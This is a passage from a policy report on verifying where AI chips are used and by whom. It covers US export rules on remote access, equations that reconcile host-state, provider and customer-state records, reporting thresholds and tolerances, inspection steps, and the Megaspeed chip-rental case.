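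BIS can now attach conditions to a Malaysian company's chips, as it has done for the Gulf. For example, it could ask for regular customer lists. Data centres in the five countries may also have become eligible for the Data Center VEU programme, with its half-yearly inventories and customer lists, but applying is voluntary.

The licence requirement for these five countries does not apply to chips going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the US-headquartered companies must file these reports monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. Often this will be the same company, for instance when a hyperscaler ships servers to its own data centre in Johor. If Nvidia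 or a Taiwanese server maker ships them directly, the two accounts conflict and it is less clear who must file, though Morrison Foerster's account is more specific.

BIS's summary does not list what a report must contain. Since reporting is a condition for shipping chips without a licence, a report would most naturally give the type and number of chips, the recipient and the destination. Like other export records, such a report would not name the tenants.

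Even a report limited to shipments could help check a host state's inventory. If US companies reported sending 40,000 chips to Malaysia in 2027 and Malaysia's inventory of US-owned chips rose by 25,000, somebody would need to explain the difference. But to calculate the total number of chips in the country, a verifier would also need to know how many were there in November 2026 and how many had since failed or left.

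### Checking customers, applying for licences and reporting

The rule requires due diligence, licences and reports. These are separate duties that produce different information, and they do not necessarily give BIS a list of cloud customers.

| Duty | Who has it | What it should reveal | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who the customer is | Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories | Direct or indirect ownership or control from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Nobody, unless BIS asks or a licence is needed |
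| Apply for a licence | Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, including a data centre that changes their use | Planned large rentals to Chinese customers; planned shipments to the five countries | BIS, in advance |
| Report | The exporter or the US-headquartered recipient | Probably chips shipped to US companies in the five countries | BIS, monthly |

To decide whether it needs a licence, a data centre has to trace each large customer's ownership far enough to know whether the ultimate parent is Chinese, which ordinary cloud records don't show. It would record a Chinese parent. For other customers, it might record only that it found no link to China, so a verifier would not learn the name of a French or Indian parent, for example. In either case, the data centre company keeps the file.

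A licence application could come closest to a provider report. To judge a case, BIS would presumably want to know who the Chinese customer is, how much capacity it will have, where and for how long. BIS already asks for the names of some remote users when it licenses H200s for China. In August 2026 the regulations also required applicants for AI chip licences to state the total TPP of each item, according to the copy kept by CustomsMobile. However, that passage refers to the country allocations of the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS may have deleted it along with the rest of that rule. An application also describes a plan, and the customer may take fewer chips than the operator expected or leave after three months. BIS would find out only if the licence required a follow-up report.

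In the Malaysian example, all three duties could fall on the US provider. It ships 10,000 H100s to its own data centre, needs no licence because it is an American company, and reports the shipment. It then checks its prospective tenants. The Chinese firm wants 4,000 chips, or about 63 million TPP, so the provider applies for a licence. A French firm wants another 3,000, and the provider signs the contract after concluding that no Chinese company owns the firm. BIS now knows about the 10,000 chips and the planned Chinese rental, but apparently cannot learn of the French rental unless it asks. If France declared 3,000 H100s in use abroad, nothing BIS receives under these duties would confirm or contradict the figure.

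The reports would be most useful for checking what Malaysia declares about its inventory, while the licence files would be most useful for checking what China declares about its use of compute abroad. Neither would help much with any other customer state.

### Fewer rentals to report

The more willing the US government is to grant licences, the more complete the licence files will be. If BIS approves most Chinese rentals with conditions, it will build up a good record of them, but if it refuses them, the operators will have to end the contracts or hide them.

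Verification does not get harder when a rental ends. If the Chinese firm stops renting its 4,000 chips in Malaysia and trains on chips inside China instead, an inventory of chips on Chinese territory would cover the training run without a provider report. A prohibition that worked perfectly would end undeclared Chinese rentals of US chips.

The hidden rentals are more troublesome because the prohibition gives everyone involved a reason to keep quiet. Before November 2026, a provider's Chinese customer was a commercial secret, but a truthful report could now be evidence against a provider that has no licence. Host states also have a reason to stay silent, since BIS says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It says the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system, and blacklisting of the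 foreign companies involved. A Malaysian official who found 4,000 unlicensed chips serving a Chinese firm might hesitate to declare them, knowing that US officials would read the declaration. China would also have little reason to declare the chips if doing so meant that its firm lost access.

Mirror reporting works best when the parties have different reasons to report or conceal a transaction, so that comparing their reports exposes a lie by one of them. Here all three would want to hide the same rental. This is a serious drawback of using an export-control rule to check declarations, and better forms would not fix it. An agreement could reduce the problem by making rentals lawful if the parties declare them, or by barring the use of the reports to punish providers. Either change would require the United States to give up part of the November rule's purpose.

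### Legal doubts and first reactions

Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS now treats old rentals as possible violations, providers will be more reluctant to hand over records from before November 2026, which a verifier would want as a baseline.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment, and Johnson reports that it cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for doing so. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations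 told Stan. The rule is probably still valid, since BIS issued it, but its details might be less settled than usual because the officials who have to apply the threshold didn't draft it.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the choice of countries because BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for the risk of diversion, and does not show that new licences would reduce that risk more than better enforcement of the old rules. The article mentions the investigation of the Singapore company Megaspeed as background, but BIS does not give that case as a reason.

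Singapore's government was reviewing the controls the day after their release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Other Asian governments seem to have said little in public. Asian governments' reactions matter more here than for an ordinary export rule because they would be the host states under any agreement, and might have to decide whether American reports about data centres on their territory were helpful or intrusive.

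The comments due in January should make the companies' views clearer. Morrison Foerster has advised operators, cloud providers and chip designers to consider raising concerns, and names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues. A higher threshold would mean fewer applications, so BIS would learn of fewer rentals. Clearer rules on adding up sites would help both operators and verifiers.

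### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed a bill on the same subject, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. The bill would add remote access to these activities, so BIS could require a licence for using a chip over a network even if there were no shipment or change of use to regulate.

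The Act would make the clearest difference inside the United States. When Oracle installs chips in a data centre in Virginia and rents them to ByteDance, nothing leaves the country, and § 744.24 does not seem to apply. The Act would give BIS the power to regulate that rental. It would also give the controls on existing contracts abroad a firmer legal basis, since BIS would no longer depend on an argument about what counts as a transfer.

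The Act would not by itself create a register of customers or require any provider to report. BIS would have to write further rules, which could require reports of chip-hours, sites and ultimate parents, or only a licence application from the few customers BIS worries about. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

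## How would the three sets of records be compared?

Chips that a foreign firm rents should appear in the host state's inventory, the provider's report and the customer state's declaration, so anyone with all three can add up the figures and check whether they agree. None of the US rules requires providers and states to report every figure needed for this. This section therefore assumes an agreement under which host states, customer states and providers must send an international verifier reports covering the same half-year.

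### Two equations

Earlier, T stood for the number of chips on a state's territory and A for the number abroad that its own entities use. The verifier needs both of these and two further quantities, all as averages over the half-year in H100-equivalents:

- T<sub>B</sub> is the inventory that host state B declares.
- L<sub>B</sub> is the part of that inventory that B's own entities use, according to B.
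- R<sub>BC</sub> is the capacity in B that providers report renting to entities from customer state C.
- A<sub>C</sub> is the capacity that C declares its entities use abroad.

B's inventory should equal the capacity used at home plus the capacity rented to foreigners. If the foreign customers come from C, D and so on, then

T<sub>B</sub> = L<sub>B</sub> + R<sub>BC</sub> + R<sub>BD</sub> + …

C's declared use abroad should equal the sum of the provider reports that name its entities. If they rent in B, E and so on, then

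A<sub>C</sub> = R<sub>BC</sub> + R<sub>EC</sub> + …

The figures for R come from companies and the others come from governments.

The equations only work if every chip has exactly one user. A chip that nobody rents should therefore count as used by its owner, and a foreign provider that keeps chips for its own work should report them as if it rented them to itself.

The first equation has a weakness because B supplies both T and L. If a provider left a customer out of its report, B could raise L by the same amount and the equation would still balance. Providers should therefore also report a total for local customers, which would confirm at least the rented part of L.

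The IAEA does a similar calculation for nuclear material. It takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what left and compares the result with a physical count. For items that inspectors can count individually, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. For bulk material such as powder, the agency expects some difference because nobody can measure it exactly. Chips are countable items, but computing operations are more like powder because estimating them requires an assumption about utilisation. This is another reason to keep the accounts in chips and chip-hours.

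B can update its inventory in the same way, by adding arrivals and subtracting removals. Broken chips should make little difference. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, B would replace about 450 of every 100,000 chips a year.

### An illustration with three states

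The numbers in this table are invented. The columns show three situations that a verifier might face, all in H100-equivalents.

| | Gap in C's figures | Gap in B's figures | Chips in no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory declared by B | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Local use declared by B | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Reported rentals to customers from C | 45,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Reported rentals to other foreigners | 15,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
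| **B's inventory minus all use** | **0** | **−15,000** | **0** |
| Use abroad declared by C | 30,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| **Reported rentals to C minus C's declaration** | **15,000** | **0** | **0** |

B's figures add up (40,000 + 45,000 + 15,000 = 100,000), but C declares only 30,000 of the 45,000 that providers report, leaving 15,000 unexplained. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s could do about 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in six months, nearly four times the training run in the Malaysian example.

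The verifier can't yet tell whether C or the providers are wrong, but B's figures offer a clue. If the providers had invented 15,000 rentals, real use in B would be only 85,000 chips, and another 15,000 would be idle. That is possible, but the verifier can check. With only two sets of records, the verifier wouldn't have this clue.

**Gap in B's figures.** C now declares the full 45,000 chips, but providers report 75,000 rented to foreign customers. With local use, the total is 115,000, which exceeds B's declared inventory of 100,000. Either B has more chips than it declared, or somebody has overstated how many are in use. The other customer states' declarations would help show which. If they add up to 15,000, the providers' reports are probably too high. If they add up to 30,000, customers and providers agree on the rentals, and the error is more likely to be in B's inventory.

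**Chips in no record.** Suppose B has 120,000 chips but declares only 100,000. A firm from C uses the other 20,000 in an undeclared building, and neither C nor the provider reports the rental. True use is 40,000 + 65,000 + 15,000 = 120,000, which equals the true inventory. With 20,000 missing from both figures, they still match at 100,000. The two figures for C's use abroad also match, at 45,000 instead of the true 65,000. Since every total agrees, the comparison gives no sign that the chips exist.

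### Guilty and innocent explanations

Most of the gaps a verifier found would probably be innocent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already runs a similar comparison of states' declared imports and exports of certain industrial chemicals that can also be used to make weapons. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a mismatch counts as a "transfer discrepancy" only if it exceeds a set quantity. Even with this allowance, the OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 larger transfers declared for 2023 (70%) and 581 of the 817 declared for 2019 (71%).

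Many discrepancies have mundane causes. Drafting errors are among the most frequent, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022). Officials mistype a number, or enter litres instead of kilograms. Some countries use the comma as a decimal mark, so "1,500 tonnes" there means one and a half tonnes.

The record is much better for the most tightly controlled chemicals, where states notify the OPCW of individual transfers. Both sides had reported 28 of the 29 transfers declared for 2023. Large compute rentals might be more like these transfers, because there are relatively few of them and each has a contract and an invoice.

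| Gap | Guilty explanations | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Providers report more rentals to C than C declares | C hides rentals; a provider invents some, perhaps under pressure from its government | C doesn't know what its firms rent; reserved against used capacity; peak against average; different dates; different chip conversion; disputed nationality |
| C declares more than providers report | A provider hides a customer; C exaggerates to get a higher limit later | C's firms rent from providers outside the scheme, or rent too little for a provider to report |
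| Use in B exceeds B's inventory | B hides chips; a provider gives B as the location of chips that are elsewhere | Overselling; two firms report the same chips; new chips arrived after B's count; different chip conversion |
| B's inventory exceeds use | A provider hides a customer; B lists chips that somebody has smuggled out | Nobody reported the idle chips; small tenants fall below the reporting threshold |

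Several of the innocent causes are large enough to explain all or most of the 15,000 missing from C's declaration:

- **Reserved against used capacity.** C's firms reserve 45,000 chips but keep only two-thirds of them busy. Providers report the reservation and C reports 30,000 in use.
- **Peak against average.** The firms rent 15,000 chips from January to March and 45,000 from April to June. The peak is 45,000 and the average is about 30,000.
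- **Different reporting dates.** C takes stock on 1 January and the providers on 30 June, so a contract for 15,000 chips that began in March is only in the providers' figures. The OPCW has this problem with shipments that leave one country in December and reach another in January, which can create a discrepancy in both years.
- **Chip conversion.** The firms rent 18,000 B200s. That is 45,000 H100-equivalents at 2.5 per chip, but 36,000 at 2 per chip. The right rate depends on the number format and the type of work, so two honest parties could agree on the number of chips and still be 9,000 apart.
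- **Disputed nationality.** A firm founded in C has moved its headquarters to Singapore, while most of its staff have stayed behind. The provider lists its 15,000 chips under C, and C considers the firm Singaporean. If Singapore agrees and declares the chips, its declaration will exceed the provider reports by the same 15,000. Two gaps of equal size in opposite directions are a good hint that somebody has put a customer under the wrong state.

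Overselling can inflate B's figures instead. A provider with 60,000 chips might sell contracts for 75,000 because it expects some customers to be idle at any given time. This seems more plausible for small hourly rentals than for a large reserved cluster, whose tenant would soon notice missing chips. Resale is probably a more common cause of inflated figures. If one provider leases 15,000 chips to another, which rents them to a developer, and both report a rental, 60,000 chips appear as 75,000.

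### Tolerances and reporting thresholds

Precise definitions would remove many of these gaps but not the typing errors, so the verifier also needs a tolerance, the largest gap it will ignore. With a wider tolerance, the verifier raises fewer false alarms but misses more real violations.

Suppose honest reports on C's 45,000 chips still differ by a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5%, or 2,250 chips. The table shows the effect of three tolerances.

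| Tolerance | Honest comparisons that cause an alarm | Chance of noticing 4,000 hidden chips | Chance of noticing 15,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,250 | 32% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 4,500 | 5% | 41% | Over 99% |
| 6,750 | 0.3% | 11% | Over 99% |

With 100 such comparisons every half-year, the narrowest tolerance would produce about 32 false alarms, and the middle one about five. Any of the three would detect the 15,000 missing chips. But the middle tolerance would, more often than not, miss a single rental of 4,000 chips, the size of the one in the Malaysian example.

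The verifier can improve these odds by keeping a running total, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. If C hides the same 4,000 chips for four half-years, the gaps add up to about 16,000. Random errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only 4,500, and a gap of 16,000 would be very hard to attribute to chance. Errors of definition do not cancel out, so the verifier would have to resolve them first.

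Setting the tolerance as a percentage would be risky, because the discrepancy it allows grows with the total. Baker and colleagues warn that verification methods may be too imprecise to detect a small share of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese firms use 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely, so a 5% tolerance would allow a discrepancy of about 51,500 H100-equivalents. In six months, that many chips could do roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40% utilisation.

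It would be better to base the tolerance on what the agreement prohibits. If it banned undeclared training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a violator would need about 15,600 H100s for six months, so the tolerance should be well below that. How far below is a matter of judgement. When the IAEA matches states' reports of nuclear transfers, it ignores only amounts under about 0.002 of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material for one bomb. The same fraction of 15,600 H100s is about 30 chips. That seems much too strict for compute, since Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s.

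A reporting threshold, by contrast, is the size of rental below which a provider need not report. Suppose it is 1,000 H100-equivalents, and 20 unrelated start-ups from C rent 700 each. If C honestly declares all of them, its figure will be 14,000 higher than the providers'. If C may also leave out small rentals, this false alarm disappears, but the comparison will miss any rentals that somebody has deliberately kept small. The OPCW describes a similar problem with chemicals, where both countries count only traders above a minimum quantity. In its example, the exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes of a chemical and the importing country declares 2.6 tonnes.

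Providers could avoid this problem by naming only their large customers and giving one combined total for the small customers from each state. The equations would still include every rental, and the start-ups would keep their privacy. The threshold for naming a customer should also reflect how long a rental lasts. Avellar and Grunewald suggest setting it in GPU-hours per quarter, so that a long rental would count for more than a short one, which is not the case under the November 2026 rule.

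### A common data format

Avellar and Grunewald propose a compute provisioning audit, which is close to a provider report. Twice a year, a cloud provider would add up the compute it supplied to each customer, using its billing records and its logs of which clusters it assigned to whom. It would check the sum against the total accelerator-hours it had billed, then send the result to BIS or an accredited auditor. They designed the audit to enforce US export controls, though they say their methods could also help monitor international agreements. They rate its effectiveness as medium, because a sophisticated customer could evade it.

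Cloud providers would report each customer's compute in operations, assuming a default utilisation where they have no measurement. A verifier comparing states' declarations would also want the chip-hours.

The minimum for a three-way comparison might look like this:

| Field | Host state | Provider | Customer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, under an agreed code | Yes | Yes | Host state is enough |
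| Chip model and number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start and end dates | When chips arrived or left | Of each rental | Of each rental |
| Chip-hours reserved in the half-year | Total for local users | For each customer | For each entity |
| Customer's legal name and registration number | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ultimate parent and its headquarters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Provider's name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract number, and the supplier's if the chips are sublet | No | Yes | Yes |

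Average capacity is chip-hours divided by the hours in the period. The first six months of a non-leap year have 4,344 hours, so a report of 195 million chip-hours on H100s would mean an average of about 45,000 chips. The supplier's contract number would let the verifier recognise sublet chips and count them only once.

The parties would also have to agree on some rules. The verifier should publish one table for converting chips and do the conversion itself. Everyone should report reserved capacity, even if they also report how much was in use. Each customer should be counted under the state where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, with a procedure for disputed cases. C should break its declaration down by host state, because in a single total, 15,000 chips missing for B could be offset by 15,000 too many for Japan. Anyone who corrects a report should identify the entry they are changing,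 as the IAEA already requires, so that nobody can quietly rewrite an old figure after learning what the others reported.

Providers could probably fill in most of their column from existing records, except for the customer's ultimate parent company. The customer state's column may be harder to fill in, because C's government might not know what its firms rent abroad unless a domestic law requires them to report it.

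Software could do much of the matching. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a machine-readable format for exporters' customer checks. BIS would automatically compare these checks with licences and shipment records. The system would flag missing reports, duplicates and reports filed for the wrong facility, and officials would review the flagged cases. The format also includes the customer's intended use, results from checks against blacklists and a risk rating, which matter for export control but aren't needed for the equations.

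### From query to inspection

When a gap exceeds the tolerance, the verifier should start with the cheapest step. Baker and colleagues suggest beginning with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation of the facility or organisation in question, and more intrusive methods only if those fail. For the 15,000 chips missing from C's declaration, the order might be:

1. **A query.** The verifier asks C and the providers for their lists of contracts, preferably before telling either side the other's total, since a party that knows the target can adjust its figures to fit. The lists may differ by a single contract, which C might then admit to having overlooked.
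2. **A document request.** If C denies the contract or says that the customer isn't Chinese, Indian or whatever C's nationality is, the verifier asks for the contract, invoices, proof of payment, company registry entries and the provider's allocation logs.
3. **An inspection.** If the documents don't settle the matter, inspectors visit the data centre. B would have to let them in, although the dispute is between C and a provider.

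The nuclear and chemical agencies have routines for asking states about mismatched records. Every three months, the IAEA sends a state a list of the nuclear shipments and receipts it could not match. The OPCW sends letters about discrepancies, with a reply form on which officials choose a cause from a list. One option is that the state checked its figures and found nothing wrong, so some gaps evidently stay unexplained. Late reports also cause delays. In 2024, only 76 of the 102 states that filed declarations about the previous year's chemical activities met the deadline.

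An inspection would be better at settling the gap in B's figures than the gap in C's. Inspectors can count chips to find out whether there are 100,000 or 115,000. But a rack of chips looks the same whoever rents it, so for C's gap they would depend on the provider's software and staff.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the operator send inspectors its inventory, serial numbers and floor plan in advance. Inspectors would then check a random sample of the chips, photograph them and write up any discrepancies. Avellar and Grunewald also describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and set out non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers for the inspectors to find. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines run. A live video tour, in which an inspector tells the staff where to point the camera, would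 be cheaper but easier to fake.

Most gaps should not lead to an inspection. In 2024, when the OPCW dealt with those 567 discrepancies, no state requested a challenge inspection, the convention's procedure for one state to demand an inspection of another. The OPCW did carry out 200 routine inspections of chemical sites. In 108 of them, the main follow-up was or included a recommendation to give more information in future declarations.

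If C still can't explain the missing chips, Baker and colleagues suggest further measures, such as switching off some of the suspect clusters during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a state from splitting one large violation into many small ones.

### What this adds to sales, satellite and power data

Other evidence would be better for finding chips, but it rarely identifies the customer.

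| Evidence | 15,000 rentals missing from C's declaration | 15,000 chips missing from B's inventory | 20,000 chips in no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way comparison | Shows a gap | Shows a gap | Shows nothing |
| Chip sales records | Show nothing | May show a gap | May show a gap |
| Satellite and power data | Show nothing | Probably too imprecise | May reveal the building |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* proposes that national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors, and compare them with the clusters that owners declare. International inspectors would check samples of the records. If the records showed sales of 120,000 chips to B, comparing them with B's declaration would reveal the 20,000 hidden chips. But sales records don't identify the tenant, and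 Avellar and Grunewald point out that export records show everything shipped so far, not what is on site now. Provider reports would add the tenant's name and the dates.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because such sites may be hard to find and partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run across several sites. Wasil and colleagues think infrared satellite images could reveal hidden data centres by their heat, though an operator might put one underground or inside a power plant. They expect rough electricity data to catch only large violations.

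At the earlier figure of 13 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, the 20,000 hidden chips would need about 26 megawatts, which might attract attention at a supposed warehouse. The 15,000 chips missing from B's inventory would be much harder to spot if they were in declared data centres. They would raise the total power demand from about 130 to 150 megawatts, and a difference in chip efficiency could easily account for the increase.

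These methods would still be needed alongside the comparison, to find chips missing from all three sets of records. Checks on what the chips are doing would also be needed, because even if B, C and the providers agreed on all 45,000 rented chips, C's firms could still have used them for a prohibited training run.

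## Which rentals would the records miss?

A verifier can compare only what somebody has reported. A rental may go unreported because the provider does not know who its customer really is or has no duty to report it. Some foreign use of AI compute involves no rental. The table sorts the main gaps by how each would affect the records.

| Blind spot | Host state's inventory | Provider reports |
|---|---|---|
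| Customer behind another company | Complete | Rental appears under the wrong state |
| Use split into small rentals | Complete | Each rental falls below the threshold |
| Chips the user owns abroad | Complete | No rental to report |
| Provider outside the reporting state's reach | Complete | No report |
| Smuggled chips | May list chips that have left | No report |
| Access to a finished model | Complete | Name the model's developer, not its customers |

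Several of these came up in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and is now under criminal investigation in the United States.

### The Megaspeed case

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and put its chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The newspaper noted that this was not necessarily illegal. Malaysia's trade ministry said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in other firms' data centres and brings its own servers (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

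Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They add up to $13.3 billion, but that total includes deposits, loans and overlapping entries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, appears frequently as a customer. The records do not name the end users or show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed rented much of its infrastructure to Alibaba, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026).

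Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has hired a US law firm to count all its GPUs, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 and is cooperating with investigators.

The US Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Federal agents visited the company that June, and the Justice Department then took the lead. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its blacklist, the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot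 Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation into possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia in February 2025. A year later, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of such an offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. The investigation of the company continues, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Malaysia is reviewing whether anyone improperly re-exported the chips.

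A provider report could have contained details like those in the internal records. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for 249 modules of Nvidia GB300 chips. A $1.1 billion agreement, which The Straits Times lists among those with Apex, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity by 28 February 2026. (One petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.) If each module is a standard Nvidia rack, it holds 72 chips at about 2.5 petaflops each for 16-bit numbers, or 180 petaflops in total. The 249 racks would then provide 44,820 petaflops, exactly the capacity in the agreement.

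Malaysian trade records also fit. Bloomberg found that they show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is close to the 17,928 that the 249 racks would hold. The order, the import and the customer agreement therefore probably concern the same machines, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, although Reuters could not establish which transactions had been fulfilled.

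If Megaspeed did install these chips for Apex, the various records would have shown roughly this:

| Record | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Malaysia's inventory | About 18,000 GB300s that belong to Speedmatrix |
| Data centre landlord's files | A tenant and its electricity use |
| Megaspeed's provider report | Apex as the customer, with the number of chips, site and dates |
| The same report with the ultimate parent | Alibaba, and so China as the customer state |
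| China's declaration of use abroad | The same chips, if China knew of them and declared them |
| Customer files under the 2024 US proposal | Probably nothing, because Megaspeed is not a US company |

### Customers behind other companies

Apex has a Singapore address, so a provider that recorded only the contracting party would have reported a Singaporean customer. Apex's immediate parent is a Cayman Islands company, and Alibaba Group is at the top of the ownership chain. Journalists traced this in corporate records, so an ownership check would probably have found the link to Alibaba. Such a check is less likely to work if a customer uses nominees to hide its real owner.

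These rentals can be large. A person familiar with the deals told Reuters that Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 80,000 H100s for three years.

The remedy is to trace every large customer to its ultimate parent company. BIS assumed in 2024 that an ordinary identity check would take 20 minutes, but tracing a chain of offshore companies could take days and require a paid investigator. US rules have effectively required such tracing for possible Chinese customers only since November 2026, too recently to judge the results.

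Resellers need their own reporting duty, because checking who owns a reseller reveals its parent company but not its customers. Alibaba sells cloud services, so even a report naming it might not identify who used the chips. Each firm in the chain would have to report its customer and the contract under which it got the capacity. BIS proposed in 2024 that foreign resellers check their customers' identities, but it never brought the rule into force and did not know how many firms would have borne the cost.

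Reseller reports could also count chips twice. Megaspeed's records include about $300 million in cloud-service agreements between its Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries. A verifier would have to remove these agreements from the total.

Login records can help identify a hidden customer, but not if its staff travel to the host state, because their logins then don't look foreign. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with training data on hard drives and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government was checking the report, according to Fortune (2025).

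### Use split into small rentals

If providers report only rentals above a threshold t, a customer can keep almost n × t chips out of the reports by splitting its rentals among n providers. With a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents and 20 providers, it could rent nearly 20,000 H100-equivalents unreported, enough for around 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in six months at 40% utilisation.

This figure probably overstates the risk for a single training run, because the chips would have to exchange results between sites owned by different companies. Splitting work between companies is easier for inference, small experiments and generating training data, which can run as separate jobs.

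A central body could pool the reports and add up the use of all customers with the same ultimate parent, but providers would also have to send it data on rentals below the threshold. That would create a database of commercial secrets that competitors and intelligence agencies would want to steal. Providers could reduce the risk by replacing small customers' names with a shared code and revealing a name only when the combined total passed the threshold. But all subsidiaries of one parent would need the same code, so somebody would first have to check who owns each customer.

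Nobody appears to have tried pooling for AI compute. The linked-site provision in the November 2026 rule covers only an operator dividing capacity among its own connected data centres. The combined totals for small customers suggested earlier would take less work than full pooling, but they would not show whether one firm is behind many of the rentals.

### Chips that the user owns

A company can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, install them in rented space and use them itself. No cloud provider is involved, and the landlord does not bill for chip-hours. Chinese companies have needed a licence to buy advanced US chips this way since 2023, so lawful cases should be uncommon. The gap is probably much bigger for American companies, which own large data centres abroad.

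The size of this gap is hard to estimate because analysts often can't tell owned chips from rented ones. At the DayOne campus in Johor, for example, the owner of the chips is unknown.

Financing can make the distinction even less clear. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found corporate records showing that Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. A pledge does not make Apex the owner, and a customer who pays billions in advance has an ordinary reason to want security. But two honest officials could disagree about whether such an arrangement was a rental.

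The simplest remedy is to require everyone who owns more than a certain number of chips to report every user, including themselves. The host state could enforce this because the chips are on its territory. The drawback is that universities, banks and other organisations with their own clusters would also have to report. The closest US attempt is the Data Center Validated End User programme, which no data centre appears to have joined.

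### Providers beyond the reporting state's reach

A US reporting requirement for American cloud companies would miss providers like Megaspeed. Megaspeed's largest listed orders include 3,450 H100 servers and 3,066 H200 servers, with eight chips each. Together with the 249 racks of GB300s, they come to about 97,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese remote access. Some of these orders may not have been delivered. Two of the four Chinese rentals tabulated earlier involve providers from Britain and Japan, and total another 53,000 H100-equivalents.

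The US government can impose requirements on foreign providers through the chips they buy, as it now does in five countries. An international agreement would work better if the host state required reports from every provider on its territory. Malaysia would need to build much of this system. It has required permits for re-exporting high-performance US AI chips since July 2025, but companies can still import AI chips without a permit. Small providers would also have to pay for ownership checks, whose cost hyperscalers can spread over many more customers. If only some states required reports, a provider could set up in a state that didn't.

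### Smuggled chips

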